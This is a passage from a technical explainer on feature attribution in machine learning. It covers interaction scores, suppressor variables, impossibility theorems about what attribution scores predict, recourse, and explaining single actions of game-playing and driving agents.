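| IG and Shapley value | 0 | – | 3 each | – |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/2 | −1 | 1.5 each | 3 |
| Synergy function, Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap | 1 | −2 | 0 each | 6 |

The pair scores for Integrated Hessians combine $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$. The last row shows that neither part of the heater does anything alone, which is an improvement. But each pair has only one score, which would be the same if the switch and the dial exchanged roles. To find out which feature is the gate, someone still has to vary the features and watch the output.

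The disagreement between IG and the Shapley value also arises between interaction methods whenever a joint effect involves more features than the methods score together. For $x_1^2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the Shapley–Taylor index for pairs gives each pair 1/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's Sum of Powers, which takes exponents into account as IG does, gives 3/8 to each pair containing $x_1$ and 1/4 to the pair of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

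### The number of scores

With $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n - 1$ groups of all sizes.

| Features | Single features and pairs | Groups of up to three | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | About $10^{30}$ |
| 4,096 (a 64 × 64 image) | 8,390,656 | About 11.5 billion | About $10^{1233}$ |

Few people could read 5,050 scores for one prediction. Computing them can also be slow. *Explaining Explanations* timed several methods on 1,000 inputs to a small network. With 500 features, estimating the Shapley interaction index for all pairs would have taken about 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples for the estimate. Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods when there were few features, but it scaled better because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives in parallel.

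Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the work by using IG to find a small set of influential words and then computing interactions only among those. This shortcut can discard features that matter only in combination. Both switches of the staircase light, for example, have an IG score of 0, so their interaction would never be computed.

When the relevant words do survive, pair scores can be informative. In the review phrase "won't be disappointed", Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the interaction capturing the negation equalled 77.8% of the total change in the model's output. *Explaining Explanations* compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained language model classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions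 were mostly negative, including one between "movie" and "bad". These pair scores help explain why only the pretrained model classified the sentence correctly.

Tests on artificial data are more systematic. *Explaining Explanations* built a task from 10 features and 20 interacting pairs, and trained a network whose predictions correlated above 0.99 with the correct answers. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring interactions, retrained the network and measured how fast the error grew. They report that Integrated Hessians beat all four rival methods on all five kinds of interaction, though in the caption for one kind they make an exception for the much slower Shapley interaction index.

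### Suppressor variables

Features can also depend on each other through the data when the model itself has no interaction. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple case. The quantity to predict, $z$, is either 1 or −1. One sensor measures it with noise $\eta$ added, and another measures only the noise:

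$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ removes the noise and predicts $z$ perfectly, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $z$. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. In a photograph, background pixels that record the general lighting can be suppressor variables, because a model can use them to correct the brightness of the object.

If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. With a baseline of zeros, IG and the Shapley value both give scores of 4 and −3, since they agree on any linear model. The second feature, which carries no information about the answer by itself, gets a score three times the output in magnitude.

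The paper's more general version gives the two features random noise with an adjustable correlation. In one of its settings, with a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the best linear classifier has weights of about 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor has the larger weight. (The paper's printed formula for IG contains squares of the inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the suppressor's score is still nonzero unless it matches its baseline.)

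Wilming and colleagues found that most of the methods they studied give the suppressor some importance. These include gradients, LIME (which fits a simple model near the input), and Shapley values with either marginal or conditional averaging. Pixel deletion does too, so the usual deletion tests give higher scores to methods that highlight suppressors. A few methods give the suppressor no importance, including one that scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 0 for $x_2$.

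An earlier study, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same behaviour in simulations. It cautions that the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

Whether these scores are mistakes depends on the question. Changing $x_2$ changes the model's output, so a score of 0 would misdescribe the model. But people often assume that an important feature is related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that manipulating a suppressor may have no effect on the target in the real world, even though it changes the prediction. A doctor who treated a symptom because the scores highlighted it could be treating something irrelevant to the disease.

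Wilming and colleagues propose counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This definition correctly excludes suppressors, but also excludes the switches of the staircase light. If all four combinations of switch positions are equally common, the light is on half the time whether the upstairs switch is up or down, and the same is true of the downstairs switch. Neither switch is associated with the light by itself, so neither would count as important, although together they determine whether the light is on.

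### Images with known answers

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested attribution methods on images in which they had placed the relevant pixels themselves. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a T, an L or both, each made of four squares, on a noisy background. They made 40,000 images for each combination of four rules and three backgrounds.

| Rule | What distinguishes the two classes |
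|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the background's brightness values instead of adding to them |
| Moved and rotated | A T or an L anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations |
| Exclusive-or | Both shapes in every image, each added or subtracted; the class depends on whether the signs match |

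The backgrounds were independent noise in each pixel, smoothed noise, and real photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel can reveal the noise under a shape and act as a suppressor.

The researchers trained three kinds of model, from logistic regression to a convolutional network, and counted a task as learned only if accuracy reached at least 80%. They applied 16 attribution methods, including IG with a baseline of zeros. For comparison, they used four maps that ignore the model: two edge-detection filters, random numbers, and the image itself. One of their measures is the share of total attribution that falls on the shapes. In the exclusive-or images, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels before their edges are softened, so a map with evenly spread scores would put about an eighth of its attribution there.

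Popular methods were often not significantly better than random maps or edge filters, and an edge filter's output doesn't depend on the model at all. The maps also differed greatly between kinds of model trained on the same task. These are poor results for anyone trying to locate the relevant part of an image.

The results are less decisive about whether a method describes its model correctly. With smoothed noise, a good model may use the background to cancel the noise, and an accurate attribution would then give the background a score. Clark and colleagues count such scores as false positives. With independent noise, the model can't use the background this way, so scores there are harder to defend, although the error could still be in the model rather than the method.

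The exclusive-or images also don't reproduce the staircase problem. The shapes have signs of 1 and −1, and a baseline of zeros lies halfway between them. An ideal model would multiply the two signs, and IG would give each shape half the credit instead of 0. The task does test whether a method can find pixels that matter only jointly. Each sign is equally common in both classes, so a single pixel of the T has no association with the class. Clark and colleagues say that their answer key for this task agrees with the earlier definition of importance, but it can't agree for single pixels. Their own wording also admits features related to the target "by construction", which avoids the problem.

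*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same images and adds brain scans with artificial lesions, which have more natural shapes and varied anatomy around them. It also tunes every attribution method's settings on separate data before the final comparison, whereas XAI-TRIS mostly used default settings. Tuning makes the comparison fairer, but people explaining a real model have no known correct attributions to tune against.

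### When one score per feature is enough

A list of scores for single inputs is a deliberate summary. Dhamdhere and colleagues, who developed an alternative, still describe ordinary attributions as "quite useful despite their simple form". They note that scoring larger groups makes an explanation more detailed but also longer. For a 20-word review, scoring every pair of words as well as every word raises the number of scores from 20 to 210.

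One score per input is enough when the purpose is to divide a total, such as an insurance premium, and everyone has accepted the rule for sharing joint effects. These scores can also show that a model uses a feature it shouldn't. By the dummy axiom, an exact nonzero score for a word that indicates religion proves that the output depends on that word. But a score of 0 doesn't prove that the output is independent of the word, as the staircase switches show.

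The scores are also adequate if the features act almost separately between the baseline and the input, which an analyst can partly check. In a model with no interactions, each feature's score equals the change in output when that feature moves from its baseline value to its input value, whether it moves before or after all the others. Computing these changes for $n$ features takes $2n + 2$ model evaluations, or 202 for 100 features.

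| Example | Moves alone | Moves last | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch of the light | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The heater's dial | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| One party in the parliament | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

If the numbers in a row differ, some features interact. The comparison needs the score because the other two numbers match in the parliament example. Matching numbers in every row would be some evidence against interactions but wouldn't rule them out, because interactions among several features can cancel.

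Single scores are unsuited to questions that contain a condition, such as whether "bad" still counts against a film after "not", or whether an agent would approach the door without the key. For a few features chosen in advance, the most direct method is to run the model on every combination and list the outputs, which takes only four runs for the staircase light.

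## Why attributions can fail to predict the effect of a change

A positive attribution for income does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the model's output, and a score near zero does not guarantee that income makes no difference. This is true even for a model with no interactions between inputs. People often make both inferences. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes an analysis of cancer trials that made the second one from Shapley values, concluding that eligibility criteria with values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patients' survival.

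### One score, two slopes

Two models each take a single input, with value 1 and baseline 0. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$ and keeps falling.

With only one feature, completeness makes its score equal to the change in output, which is 1 for both models. For the second model, IG computes this score by averaging a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and a slope of −2 over the second half. At the input, the slope is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second.

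The reverse also happens. A third model starts at 5, falls to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, and then follows the straight line exactly.

| Model | Score | Slope at the input | Output if the input rises to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Peak at 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Valley at 0.5 | −4 | 1 | 1.1 |

The first two models have the same score but respond to a change in opposite ways. The first and third models respond identically, but their scores have opposite signs.

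The saturated function that motivated IG has a gradient of 0 at an input of 2, which correctly predicts that slightly raising or lowering the input would not change the output.

The problem remains when a model has more features. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom together require each feature's score to equal the change in its own function. The argument therefore covers IG, Baseline Shapley and marginal SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values, but proving it would require a different technique.

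### The user's test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the forecast as a statistical test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user sees only the scores and applies a rule to them, possibly a randomized one. Let $h$ be the probability that the user answers "falls".

$$\text{Specificity} = \min_{\text{rising } f}\,\big[1 - h(\text{scores of } f)\big]$$

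$$\text{Sensitivity} = \min_{\text{falling } f}\, h(\text{scores of } f)$$

The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being right across all rising models, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right across all falling models. (Sensitivity here is the statistical term, unrelated to the sensitivity axioms.) A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. A rule that outputs "falls" at random 30% of the time, regardless of the scores, has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two values add up to 1 for any rule that guesses in this way.

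The theorem says that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any rule,

$$\text{Specificity} + \text{Sensitivity} \le 1$$

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as an output that stays flat near the input and one that varies.

The straight line and the peak are enough to prove it for rising and falling. Both score 1, so the rule must output "falls" with the same probability $h$ for each. It is correct for the line with probability $1 - h$ and for the peak with probability $h$, so its specificity is at most $1 - h$ and its sensitivity is at most $h$.

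For the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score $\phi$. With an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the steps are:

1. Let the model follow the chosen behaviour $g$ between $1 - \delta$ and $1 + \delta$.
2. Set its output at the baseline to $g(1) - \phi$, so that the score has to be $\phi$.
3. Join the two parts with a straight line, whose slope is $\big(g(1-\delta) - g(1) + \phi\big)/(1 - \delta)$.

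For $g(x) = 3 - 2x$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\phi = 1$, the slope is 4, which gives the peaked model. If the method averages over many baselines, one chooses the slope so that the average attribution equals $\phi$.

IG satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from its scores. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as making a different claim, that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

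### What the theorem assumes

Attributions can fail in this way only if the baseline, or some of the baselines when there are many, lies outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. In the example, a baseline of 0.9 would give scores of 0.1 for the line and −0.2 for the peak, both with the correct sign. A nearby baseline is therefore a partial remedy, but the scores then no longer compare the input with absent information. A baseline equal to the input is useless because every score is then 0.

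The second assumption is that the possible models include ones that are piecewise linear away from the input. This holds for ReLU networks of reasonable size but not for linear models, where dividing a feature's score by its change from the baseline gives exactly the slope. The theorem still applies if the models' steepness is limited, because the construction also works with gentle slopes.

The theorem also requires features that can take more than a few values. A feature that can only be 0 or 1 has no neighbourhood in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to the presence of chess pieces or words. Interactions can still cause the same failure for these features. In the staircase light example, both switches score 0, although flipping either one would turn the light on.

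Even for tiny changes, the scores can give the wrong prediction, because they still depend on a distant baseline. The gradient is more reliable for such changes. If a differentiable model's slope isn't zero, its sign correctly predicts the effect of any small enough change, though how small depends on the model. The paper's proposition uses one neighbourhood for a whole class of models, but its proof uses a separate one for each model. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too. The peaked model has a slope of 4 at 0.4, yet moving from there to 0.9 lowers the output from 1.6 to 1.2.

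### How often the sign is wrong

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that a method almost always works, so Bilodeau and colleagues also averaged over the simple models $F(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is fixed, $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They state that the score and the slope have different signs with probability between 0.25 and 0.5 if the average of $X^n$ over the baselines $X$ lies between 1/2 and 1.

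Suppose $n = 2$ and the baselines are 0.8 and −0.8, equally often. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above 0.5. The score is $0.36a - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ is above about 2.78. When $a$ is between those values, as it is in about 31% of draws, the output rises with the input but the score is negative.

The proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baselines average zero, and the result fails without it. With a single baseline of 0.9, the average of $X^2$ is 0.81, which is in the required range, but the score is $0.19a - 0.1$, and its sign is wrong in only about 1% of draws. How often the scores in this family have the wrong sign depends heavily on how far the baseline is from the input.

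### Tests on trained networks

The experiments used five standard tables of data (on wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points and chose 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs, which gave them the correct answers to two questions:

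- **Recourse:** does increasing the feature give a higher average output than decreasing it? (Recourse means a change that a person could make to get a better decision.)
- **Spurious features:** does the output vary more than it does for 80% of such perturbations? A user might ask this about a watermark on an X-ray, which the model ought to ignore.

They then tried to answer from the scores alone at 40 cut-offs, using the signed score for recourse and its size for spurious features. Plotting true positives against false positives gives a curve for each network, which can be compared with the diagonal line that random guessing would produce.

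SHAP and IG performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. None of the three was reliable, and on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for a local slope to be a good guide. They add in a poster that guessing could exceed 50% raw accuracy, because one answer was more common than the other, and that the tests didn't beat guessing by that measure either.

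The recourse result probably makes SHAP and IG look worse than they are, because of how the test uses their scores. In the linear model $2x$ with a baseline of 0, which was the average value of each table feature after rescaling, people with $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ get scores of 2 and −2, but increasing $x$ raises the output for both. A rule that treats the score's sign as the direction to change the feature is wrong about the second person, and over many people it would do little better than chance, even though IG describes this model perfectly. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from its baseline would fix this. So would using each feature's lowest value in the data as its baseline, since no feature would then be below it. This may partly explain why IG did better from the lowest values than from zeros.

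The image result is also narrow. Each feature was a single pixel, and few people ask what one pixel does. For changes much smaller than the ones tested, the networks' outputs didn't change at all at the computer's precision.

People commonly read raw scores in the way the experiments tested, so the results are still useful evidence against that practice. They are weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about changes.

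### Advice that can't be continuous

Recourse runs into another obstacle, which doesn't depend on completeness or linearity. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider two properties:

- An attribution is *robust* if it is continuous, so that similar people get similar scores.
- It is *recourse sensitive* if moving in the direction of the scores leads to a good enough outcome whenever one is within the person's reach.

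They proved that, however one measures a good outcome, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

Their example is a website that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference in brightness between the background and the person is large enough. Let $d$ be the background's brightness minus the person's. Suppose the website requires $d^2 \ge 1$, and a user can change $d$ by at most 1.

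At $d = 0.2$, the user can reach 1 but not −1, so the attribution must be positive (lighten the background). At $d = -0.2$, the user can reach only −1, so the attribution must be negative. A continuous attribution must therefore be 0 somewhere in between. A score of 0 gives no direction, although every user in that range can get the picture accepted.

IG is continuous in this example, so it must give bad advice for some pictures. With a baseline of $d = 0$, its score is $d^2$, which is 0.04 at both 0.2 and −0.2. A user at −0.2 who increases $d$ because the score is positive can reach at most 0.8, where the squared difference is 0.64 and the website rejects the picture. Recommending the nearest acceptable picture always gives good advice, but the recommended direction reverses abruptly at $d = 0$.

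Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions instead of one, so the website could offer both options. That seems clearly right for the profile picture, where there are two. Robustness and recourse are also compatible for some restricted models, including linear ones.

The two impossibility results complement each other. Fokkema and colleagues show only that every attribution method must fail at some inputs to some models. Bilodeau and colleagues' result can apply at any input, but it is limited to complete and linear methods, so it does not cover the search for a nearest acceptable input.

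*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if two features are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and the next run a model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model is then unstable, because the order of the two features flips between runs. Leaving the pair unordered makes the ranking incomplete.

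### Does extra structure help?

One objection to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is that it allows too many models. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over all these models, so one misleading pair of networks is enough to bring their sum down to 1, even if training would never produce either network.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the theorem results from overly general assumptions. They show that for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom scores each feature as its gradient times its change, plus a remainder. They bound the remainder by the model's curvature, but only for methods whose scores change little when the model's output changes little everywhere. IG isn't one of these methods. The function $\varepsilon \sin\big((x_1 - x_2)/\varepsilon\big)$ never exceeds $\varepsilon$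 in size, yet IG gives its two features scores of 1 and −1 at (1, 1) from a baseline of (0, 0), however small $\varepsilon$ is.

A bound for IG follows directly from its definition. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. At position $\alpha$ on the path, it then differs from the gradient at the input by at most $M(1 - \alpha)\lVert x - x' \rVert$. Since $1 - \alpha$ averages 1/2,

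$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,M\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If the slope at the input exceeds the right-hand side in size, then IG divided by the feature's change has the correct sign. This is realistic for a nearly linear model and a nearby baseline. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels that each differ from black by 0.5, the distance is 50, so a slope would have to exceed $25M$ in size. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite $M$ exists for them.

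In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar but more general conclusion. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about trees of limited depth. Gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions unless one also limits how large the gradients and curvature can be.

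Smoothness without a limit on curvature is not enough to make attributions reliable. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs regression models with two features in which SHAP gives a nonzero score to the feature with no influence on the prediction and a score of 0 to the feature that determines it. Anyone relying on smoothness therefore has to measure how curved the model is between the baseline and the input, and by then they could have measured the effect of the change directly.

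### Height and slope

Another reply is that the theorem tests attributions for something they were never meant to measure. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) argue that a SHAP value measures a function's height, while tests of small changes measure its slope, and they call such tests ill-posed for SHAP. They note that a cosine is 0 at some points but still depends on its input.

They propose computing the scores for a series of inputs that vary one feature at a time. For inputs of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the scores in the earlier example rise from 0.9 to 1 to 1.1 for the straight line but fall from 1.2 to 1 to 0.8 for the peak, which makes the two easy to tell apart. Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP values used this way can be used to answer every question about a class of models only if the models have no interactions.

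This correctly describes what the scores mean, but it helps users little. In a model without interactions, the differences between those scores are the differences between the model's outputs, so anyone who can compute the scores could get the same information from the outputs with far less work.

Enouen and Liu suggest a more useful practical check, which is to train an additive model (a sum of one-feature functions) on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset. If it falls well short, as in their test on photographs of birds, users should be wary. Matching predictions is stronger evidence than matching accuracy, because two equally accurate models can respond differently to a change.

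Attributions can mislead people who receive them as advice on what to change. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and colleagues, 2024) describes how lenders comply with rules on explaining decisions by listing an applicant's most important features, which many lenders identify with SHAP or LIME. In the paper's study of lending, these lists could include features that wouldn't improve the outcome if the applicant changed them. Some applicants who had no way to overturn their rejection also received reasons for it.

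### Asking the model directly

A user who wants to know what a change would do can make the change and run the model. In the first example, evaluating each function once at 1.1 is enough to show the effect. The straight line returns 1.1 and the peak returns 0.8.

Checking a whole range of values takes more evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a test for whether a feature has any effect within a range of length $\delta$. It evaluates the model at $n$ random values of the feature and reports an effect if the output moves. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and somewhere in the range it moves by at least $\varepsilon$. Then

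$$\text{Specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{Sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Specificity is 1 because an output that never changes can't trigger a false report. The fraction comes from the limit on how steeply the output can change. Where the output has changed by $\varepsilon$, it takes a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$ on either side to return to its original level, so the effect is detectable throughout a stretch of length $2\varepsilon/L$.

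For a range of 0.05, a change in output of 0.01 and $L = 1$, each evaluation has a 40% chance of landing in the revealing stretch, so five evaluations have a 92% chance of finding the effect. If the largest movement is at the end of the range, the stretch is half as long, and it takes 11 evaluations to pass 90%. Both numbers are smaller than the number of gradient computations that IG usually needs.

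The number of evaluations needed grows quickly if several features can change together. With ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance per evaluation falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% then requires roughly 20,000 evaluations. They also show that no test can do much better in the worst case. However, a user who only needs to know what happens when the whole watermark disappears can find out with one evaluation.

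Cheon and colleagues apply the same idea to lending. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the probability that a person can reach the desired decision by changing that feature alone. For example, suppose an applicant could realistically close one, two, three or four credit cards, and the model would approve the loan after three or four. If all four options count equally, the score is 1/2. If every feature scores 0, changing any one feature alone won't get the loan approved, and the lender can tell the applicant so.

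Direct queries also have limits. Someone has to choose which changes to try, and some combinations of values may be as unrealistic as the mixtures that Shapley methods create. Queries also test only the model. Entering a higher income on the application shows how the program responds, but an applicant who takes a second job to earn that income may change other entries on the form.

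## Attributing one action of an agent

To explain one action of an agent, such as why it turned right at a junction, the analyst has to make two choices before any axiom applies: which number to attribute, and what it would mean for the agent not to have seen something. Either choice can change the scores completely. Saulières counts 90 papers that explain single actions. Most of those that score features use heat maps, which only suit agents whose input is an image.

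### Which number to attribute

Suppose a driving agent chooses between left and right. Its network computes one logit (raw score) per action from two features, a road sign's arrow $x_1$ and the fuel level $x_2$:

$$z_{\text{right}} = 2x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad z_{\text{left}} = 3x_2$$

With two actions, the softmax probability depends only on the difference between the logits:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{left}})}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x_1}}$$

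The fuel level has cancelled out. With input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), IG and the Shapley value both give these scores:

| Output | Change from baseline | Arrow | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of right | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Logit of left | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Logit of right minus logit of left | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of right | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |

Fuel is the largest contributor to the logit of right, yet it has no effect on which way the agent turns. Every row satisfies the axioms, so checking them doesn't reveal this problem. A second network with logits $2x_1$ and 0 would have the same probabilities for every input, but attributing its logit of right would give fuel a score of 0. Implementation invariance doesn't rule out this discrepancy, because the two networks' logits of right are different functions. An analyst who wants to describe behaviour should therefore attribute the probability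 or a difference between logits.

With more than two actions, attributing the difference between right and left explains why the agent turned right rather than left, while attributing the probability of right explains why it turned right rather than doing anything else. If we add a third action, waiting, with a logit of 0, more fuel makes the agent less likely to wait. Fuel still gets 0 for the difference, but its Shapley value for the probability of right is 0.12, because turning right gains some of the probability that waiting loses.

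Q-values and state values are forecasts of reward. A feature that raises the expected reward of every action equally gets a high attribution for each Q-value, as fuel did for each logit, without affecting which action is best. A state value doesn't refer to any particular action. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the difference between two Q-values is a natural output to attribute. IG fails on the choice itself, coded as 1 for right and 0 for any other action, because that output is flat except where it jumps.

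Some actions are already numbers, so they can be attributed directly. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) did this for a policy that controls the compressors in a factory's compressed-air system. Air pressure and the demand forecast mattered most, and the state of the individual compressors mattered less. One of their measures averaged the absolute value of the gradient over many states, which shows how strongly an input affects the action but not in which direction.

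This doesn't carry over to actions whose numbers are only labels. Beechey and colleagues point out that some earlier studies ran SHAP on the label of a discrete action, and that averaging labels can produce a number that matches no action. The average can also match the wrong action. If north is 0, east is 1 and south is 2, the average of north and south is 1, which is the label for east.

### Isolating the chosen move

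*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which scores features for the chosen action alone. In its main chess example, White moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and a rook. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing that queen from the board lowers the Q-value of every move White could make. An earlier method by Iyer and colleagues measures the drop in the chosen move's Q-value, so it marks White's queen as important. Removing one of Black's pawns makes a different bishop move more attractive. A method by Greydanus and colleagues measures the change in all the action probabilities together, so it marks the pawn as important.

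SARFA scores each piece in four steps:

1. Remove the piece and recompute the Q-values of all moves that are legal in both positions.
2. Apply softmax to the Q-values before and after, and record the fall in the chosen move's share, $\Delta p$.
3. Apply softmax to the other moves alone, before and after, and measure how far the two distributions differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is 0 if they are identical.
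4. Set $K = 1/(1 + D)$ and combine the two measures with a harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The score is low if either $\Delta p$ or $K$ is low. A small $\Delta p$ means the piece matters about equally to all moves, and a small $K$ means that removing the piece changes the relative probabilities of the other moves.

For example, let three moves A, B and C have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so that the agent plays A.

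| Piece removed | New Q-values | Drop in A's Q-value | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −3, −4, −5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA handles the queen well but the pawn less well. The pawn would score 0.59 if $K$ were 1, so the third step removes only a fifth of its score. If removing the pawn instead raised B, already the best alternative, from 1 to 6, the pawn would score 0.70 and outrank the knight. With only two legal moves, $K$ is always 1 and the third step has no effect. The scores also depend on the units of reward, because doubling every Q-value changes the softmax shares.

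Whether the pawn should score low is debatable. In the table, removing it makes C better than A, so the agent would have played C. The pawn is therefore a good explanation of why the agent played A rather than C, even though it has no effect on the value of A.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players tried to solve fifteen puzzles, either with no map or with a map from one of the three methods. Saulières found user studies in only 55 of 238 papers in this field.

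| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 seconds |

(The paper's text says that Iyer and colleagues' maps were marginally better than none, which these figures contradict.)

The maps explained the moves of a strong chess engine, so a good map was partly a hint. The study shows that SARFA gives useful hints and that a bad map can be worse than none, but not that SARFA identifies what the engine relied on. In a second test on 100 puzzles, three stronger players marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move. SARFA's scores separated marked from unmarked pieces well, with an area under the curve of 0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this doesn't show that SARFA identifies what the engine relied on either.

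Puri and colleagues acknowledge three limits of SARFA. It only removes pieces, so it can't show that an empty square mattered. Some removals produce impossible positions, and the researchers had to forbid removing the king. SARFA also tests pieces one at a time. If two rooks guard the same square, removing either may change nothing, in which case both score 0.

### What a missing observation means

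Setting an input to zero can give an agent false information. A chess engine can still evaluate a board with one piece removed, but many agents have no comparable way to leave out an input. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent to play Minesweeper on a board of 16 squares with two hidden mines. Each square is either unopened or shows how many of its neighbours contain mines, so a zero means that all the neighbours are safe. A board of zeros would mean that the player had opened every square and found no mines, which can't happen when there are two. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, a blank board is possible, but it is the start of the game, and the agent already has an opening guess for it.

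A special placeholder for "unknown" doesn't solve the problem unless the agent saw it in training, as with mask tokens for text. Training a new agent for every set of visible features doesn't solve it either. Some of those agents may never learn a stable policy. Even if they do, each learns to play well with less information, so it acts differently from how the original agent would, especially if the original plays badly.

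The method that Beechey and colleagues propose, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), uses averages over the states that the agent actually visits. If the agent is in state $s$ and knows only the features in a set $C$, the probability of action $a$ becomes

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s', a)$$

Here $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the fraction of time the agent spends in state $s'$, out of the time it spends in all states that match $s$ on the known features. This is conditional averaging over the agent's own experience. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy limited to those features comes closer to the original policy in mean squared error.

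The method works on any trained agent without retraining, but the scores depend on both the agent's policy and its surroundings. If the same car drives in another town, it encounters a different mix of signs, so the scores change even though its policy is the same.

### Two cars that drive alike

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. The sign at the first junction shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. The problem is to determine how much the arrow and the distance each contributed to that turn.

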